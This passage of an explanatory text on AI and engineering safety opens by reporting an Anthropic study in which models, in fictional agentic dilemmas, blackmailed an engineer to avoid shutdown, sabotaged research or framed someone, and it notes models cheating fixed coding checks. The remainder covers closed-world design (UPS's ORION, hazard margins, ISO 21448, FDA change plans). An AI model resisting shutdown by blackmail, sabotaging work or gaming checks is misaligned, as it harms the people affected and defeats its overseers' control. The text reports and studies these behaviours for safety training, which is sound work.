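Developers also train general-purpose models to behave well, but that training can't cover every situation. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct this.

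They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations with a user, but in the dilemmas the model worked as an agent that could read emails and use tools. In this unfamiliar setting, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from the internet, including science fiction, about how AIs behave. For instance, in one of the dilemmas it misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The model could represent the whole situation, including that blackmail is wrong, but its training in how to behave did not carry over.

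The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas. The researchers generated thousands of them, each with an unethical shortcut that the AI declined to take, and trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on these and other examples. They measured how often each version misbehaved in three test dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
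|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the examples look much less like the test. Training on them worked as well as 28 times as much training on examples that imitated the test. The two approaches differed more in a separate automated audit for many kinds of bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the version trained to give advice had the best overall result.

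The stars and moons example from the study of shortcut learning suggests an explanation. Examples in which an AI declines to blackmail someone fit both a broad rule, "don't harm people to get your way", and a narrow one, "don't do the tempting thing in stories like this". A test made of similar stories can't show which rule a model learned. The advice contains no such stories, so a model that learned from it and passed the test probably learned something broader.

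Narrow training also made the test less useful as a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on imitation dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

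Other kinds of broad training also carried over to new situations. The researchers trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, they added tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations. The model never needed the tools, but it improved faster on the test dilemmas.

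But unfamiliar examples alone were not enough. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to match the constitution more closely, and when the researchers left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1%. They think the reasons given for an action matter more than the action itself, which also fits the difference between 15% and 3% in the table. They don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and they ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized models.

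Kutasov and colleagues do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating. For example, a coding task might give full marks to any program that passes a fixed set of checks. A model with broad knowledge may be better than a narrow one at passing those checks without solving the problem.

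## When is a closed design the right choice?

Engineers can check a closed design in ways they can't check a more open one. A validator can test every step of a plan before a robot moves. A deterministic planner always returns the same plan from the same files, so engineers can reproduce a fault and test the repair. A written description also makes it easier to find out who decided what. After the crash in Tempe, for example, investigators traced the software's wrong predictions to specific design choices. It would be much harder to find out why a general-purpose model left a knife near a child.

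These advantages matter most when a task repeats thousands of times in surroundings the operator largely controls, as in parcel delivery.

### Delivery routes at UPS

UPS has about 55,000 drivers in the United States, each with 140 to 160 stops on a typical day. A program called ORION chooses the order of the stops. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, put the cost of building and deploying it at $295 million. By December 2015 it had saved $320 million, and they expected it to save $300 million to $400 million a year once every driver used it. Holder and colleagues cite the annual figure as a saving that UPS already makes, but in the 2017 paper it is a forecast. Holland, Levis and their colleagues all worked for UPS, although a finance group outside the project verified the benefits.

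UPS knows every address on a driver's route only after staff have loaded the van. The list of stops is then complete, so it is safe to make the closed-world assumption that an address not on the list doesn't need a visit. But the driver leaves as soon as the van is loaded, and one wasted minute per driver per day would cost $15 million a year. UPS's route planner, ORION, therefore calculates a new route for every van once a minute during the four hours of loading. It uses heuristic search, which doesn't guarantee the best route, because exact methods were too slow.

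The first version looked for a low-cost route that met every delivery deadline, but testers who followed its routes in a car concluded that drivers could not use them. The order of stops changed from day to day and ignored how staff had packed the van, so drivers would have spent longer looking for packages. Some businesses would have received deliveries near the end of the day, when the driver was due to collect their outgoing packages. The map also put some customers in the wrong place. The program had solved the task it was given, but the task description omitted things that any experienced driver knew. Although UPS had been delivering packages for about a century, it had few rules for what made a route good.

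The team spent months building routes by hand to find out. They then changed the quantity that ORION minimises, which is roughly

cost = travel + waiting + penalties for lateness + penalties for an unusual order

Suppose a customer usually comes between third and tenth on the route. If ORION puts that customer fourteenth, it adds a penalty because the stop is four places too late. It also adds penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets.

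### Making the world fit the design

UPS also changed its own operations to suit the program. The usual order of stops comes from a base route, a fixed path through a neighbourhood that engineers draw up and keep for two years or more. Staff load the vans in the same order, so the packages are roughly in the right order when ORION's route begins. Before a depot could use ORION, it had to validate its base routes and update its records of how long each job takes. Every driver took two practice rides. Staff also corrected the maps using satellite positions recorded by the vans and the drivers' handheld computers.

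Preparing each UPS route took an average of six working days, or about 330,000 days for 55,000 routes. UPS was forecast to save between $5,500 and $7,300 per driver each year, which easily covers the preparation. At that rate, a company with 20 vans would save less than $150,000 a year and could not have paid for the software.

BugID's designers also controlled the conditions their system worked in, on a smaller scale, by using a jet to turn each insect for the camera. Most of the Thai eye clinics could not control their lighting.

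Holland and colleagues admit that ORION misses things a person would easily notice and that some drivers can do better. UPS can tolerate these gaps partly because each van has a driver who can go around a closed road, so an omission usually delays the van by a few minutes.

A closed system can also work well without anyone on board. NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite carried software by Steve Chien and colleagues at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory that searched its pictures for a short list of events, such as volcanic eruptions and floods. A planner could then schedule another look without waiting for instructions from the ground. The software ran for more than a decade, until NASA retired the satellite in 2017, and the laboratory credited it with cutting operating costs by over $1 million a year. Its designers protected the satellite against known hazards. For example, an instrument could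 overheat if left on too long, so the planner scheduled a command to turn it off, a second program timed it, and the satellite's older fault protection could shut it down if both failed.

A closed design suits a satellite in orbit because the satellite's path is predictable and no one will put an obstacle in its way. If a kind of event its designers hadn't listed occurred on the ground, the satellite would only miss a picture.

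### Designing around a list of hazards

When a failure could injure someone, designers need a more careful method. Dietterich describes closed-world safety engineering as four steps, which would look like this for the parcel robot:

1. Define the task and the operational design domain, the written conditions under which the designers intend the system to operate. The robot carries parcels at up to 2 metres per second on level, dry indoor floors.
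2. List the known hazards. A hazard is a set of states that are likely to lead to harm, such as moving fast close to a person or standing at the top of a staircase.
3. Set a margin of safety around each hazard.
4. Find the best way to do the task without entering any margin.

For the third step, suppose the robot starts to brake half a second after it detects a person and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. From full speed, it travels 1 metre before braking and 1 metre while braking, and it takes 1.5 seconds to stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers another 2.25 metres in that time.

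| Situation | Robot travels | Person travels | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 2 m | 2.25 m | 4.25 m |
| Half speed | 0.75 m | 1.5 m | 2.25 m |
| Full speed, wet floor (half the braking) | 3 m | 3.75 m | 6.75 m |
| Full speed, person runs at 4 m/s | 2 m | 6 m | 8 m |

In the fourth step, the planner can use the first two rows to decide whether to slow down near people or take a longer route at full speed. The other two rows show how the margin depends on the earlier steps. The operational design domain excludes wet floors, but the robot will keep moving after a spill unless a sensor detects the water or a person switches the robot off. The running person is inside the domain, but a margin of 4.25 metres is too small because the designers assumed that people walk.

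Designers can also shrink the domain when they discover a hazard the system handles badly. Waymo, for example, restricted freeway driving after its cars entered closed construction zones.

### Highly optimised tolerance

A drawback of the fourth step is that designers who optimise for cost or speed tend to use up whatever slack their list of hazards allows. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle studied this effect and called it highly optimised tolerance.

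Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* models a forest as a grid where each square holds a tree or is empty. If a spark hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The layouts that save the most trees have many firebreaks where sparks are common and large unbroken patches where they are rare. On a 32-by-32 grid, such layouts kept trees on more than 90% of the squares on average, far more than random planting could.

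But these layouts are very sensitive to mistakes. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. If the sparks start to land elsewhere, they hit the large patches.

A simpler version of the model, which Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, analyse along with two others, is easy to work through by hand. Suppose a forest has a dry half, where 90% of fires start, and a wet half, where 10% do. The forester has a fixed budget for firebreaks. A fire in a half that receives a share r of the budget burns

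1/r − 1 thousand trees

The average loss is lowest when each half's share of the budget is proportional to the square root of its probability. Here √0.9 is three times √0.1, so the dry half gets 75% of the budget. The last row below is a compromise that gives the dry half 60%.

| Budget (dry / wet) | Trees lost in a dry-half fire | Trees lost in a wet-half fire | Average loss | Average loss if the odds reverse |
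|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 75% / 25% | 333 | 3,000 | 600 | 2,733 |
| 60% / 40% | 667 | 1,500 | 750 | 1,417 |

The optimised budget cuts the average loss by 40%, but if the climate changes and the odds reverse, it loses almost three times as much as an even split. A forester can be somewhat wrong about the odds and still gain from optimising, as long as at least 75% of fires start in the dry half.

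An even split would not help against a hazard nobody listed, such as a beetle that crosses firebreaks, because both budgets go entirely to fire protection. To prepare for such a hazard, the forester would have to keep some money in reserve or choose a protection that works against many kinds of damage.

Protection against one hazard can create another. *Complexity and Robustness*, a page by Carlson's research group at UCSB, gives the example of airbags, which protect passengers in high-speed collisions but can hurt a small child in the front seat. Manufacturers responded by adding sensors that estimate the passenger's size, but these can fail too. Uber's one-second braking delay, meant to guard against false alarms, was a similar case.

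The main reply to Carlson and Doyle is that a sensible designer would not optimise so hard. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, gave the forester a strong dislike of very large fires. In their simulation, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.888, and fires that destroyed the whole forest no longer occurred. They warned that avoiding large losses could reduce the average yield more in other models. They also conjectured that such cautious designs would perform better under design errors and changed conditions, but did not test this. The 60/40 budget fits their expectation, since it raises the average loss by a quarter and roughly halves the loss if the odds reverse. Carlson and Doyle had suggested something similar, noting that engineers commonly accept less than the peak yield.

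Another criticism is about fire sizes. Carlson and Doyle showed that optimised forests have many small fires and a few enormous ones, a pattern called a power law, and offered this as an explanation for similar patterns in nature and technology. The review *Re-inventing Willis* objects that they had to assume three other power laws to get this one. Newman and colleagues found that their version of the model predicted far fewer large fires than real forests have, though Manning and colleagues report that another version fits wildfire data well. This dispute matters for explaining real fires, but it doesn't affect the budget example, because anyone who moves protection from rare hazards to common ones will lose more when a rare hazard becomes common.

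### Rules for unknown hazards

Car makers have an international standard, ISO 21448, for failures that occur when nothing is broken. Published in 2022, it covers the safety of the intended functionality, which means avoiding harm caused by the limits of a design or by foreseeable misuse. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor. The Uber car in Tempe had no reported sensor failures, so its wrong predictions were the kind of problem ISO 21448 addresses.

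The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Improve the design or restrict its use, then test it | No change needed |
| Unknown | Search for these scenarios and watch for them after release | No change needed |

A person crossing away from a crosswalk is a known hazard by this classification, and Uber could have tested for it directly. Unknown hazards are much harder to deal with. Developers can look for them with long test drives and varied simulations, but finding none is only weak evidence that none exist. If new hazards occurred three times per million miles, a fleet would still have a chance of e⁻³, or about 5%, of driving a million miles without meeting one. A million miles without a new hazard therefore rules out only rates above about three per million miles,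 and a fleet that later drove a billion miles might meet 3,000 of them. This calculation also assumes that the later miles resemble the test miles.

### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that finds a gap in its design has to change the product, and in medicine the change may need the regulator's approval. This affects many companies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised over 1,500 AI-enabled devices by April 2026, 76% of them in radiology, according to BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine*.

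In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to approve some changes to a device in advance through predetermined change control plans. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The manufacturer can then make each listed change without another application, as long as it follows the plan exactly, as the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain.

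For example, the maker of a chest X-ray program might expect hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan could describe how it will retrain the program on images from the new scanners, what accuracy each new version must reach, and how it will check that the program still works on the old ones. This would help with the distribution shift that hurt the pneumonia networks. But the plan is also a closed list of changes. If such plans had existed in 2019, nobody could have included COVID-19, and a company that wanted to add the disease a year later would have needed a new application. That seems reasonable, because a program that diagnoses a new disease needs new evidence.

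General-purpose models don't fit this system well. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. These devices can accept open-ended questions and give different answers to similar ones. *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that the agency considers it impractical to test every conceivable input and is exploring an approach modelled on the training of doctors. A device would first pass tests of its medical knowledge and safe behaviour, then show that it works in real or realistic clinical conditions. The discussion paper does not commit the FDA to this approach. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made AI guidance a priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

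### Keeping the design process ready

A change plan or a safety standard is useful only if somebody notices that the design no longer fits the world. Dietterich takes his account of this work from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, whose book *Engineering a Safer World* appeared in 2011. In her view, the system that has to be safe includes the organisations that build, operate and regulate a machine. For an automated car, that means the car's controller, the driver, the team that updates the software and the government regulators. Each has to detect and compensate for disturbances.

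Disturbances can come from inside an organisation, such as budget cuts and staff reductions, as well as from the road. Leveson argues that systems tend to drift towards the limits of safe operation over time. After a year without accidents, a company might cut the number of people who review incident reports, even though those reviews helped prevent accidents. Dietterich adds that, at present, only people detect and correct such problems.

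Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents. Members of these organisations treat near misses as warnings, are reluctant to accept simple explanations, and practise improvising. In a crisis, whoever can solve the problem takes charge, regardless of rank. A company that deploys a closed system could adopt the same habits, though they take time and money even when nothing goes wrong.

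Dietterich proposes keeping the whole design process "on standby". He regards the original design as one path through a space of possible designs. When the world changes, the designers should be able to go back and take a different path without starting over. Adding a new taxon to the insect classifier is fairly easy, since the team would collect specimens and retrain it. Handling a new kind of hazard is much harder, since it may require new sensors and new variables to describe it. In both cases, the work goes faster if the organisation still has the data, the tests and people who understand the design.

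UPS built something close to this for ORION. Staff puzzled by a route could press a key to send it, with all its data, to the researchers, who used these cases to improve the program. A correction to the map reached the whole country within 15 seconds. The company had learned the value of this by going without it. It was a pioneer of digital maps in the early 1990s, but closed that part of its business in 1995 and returned to it 15 years later.
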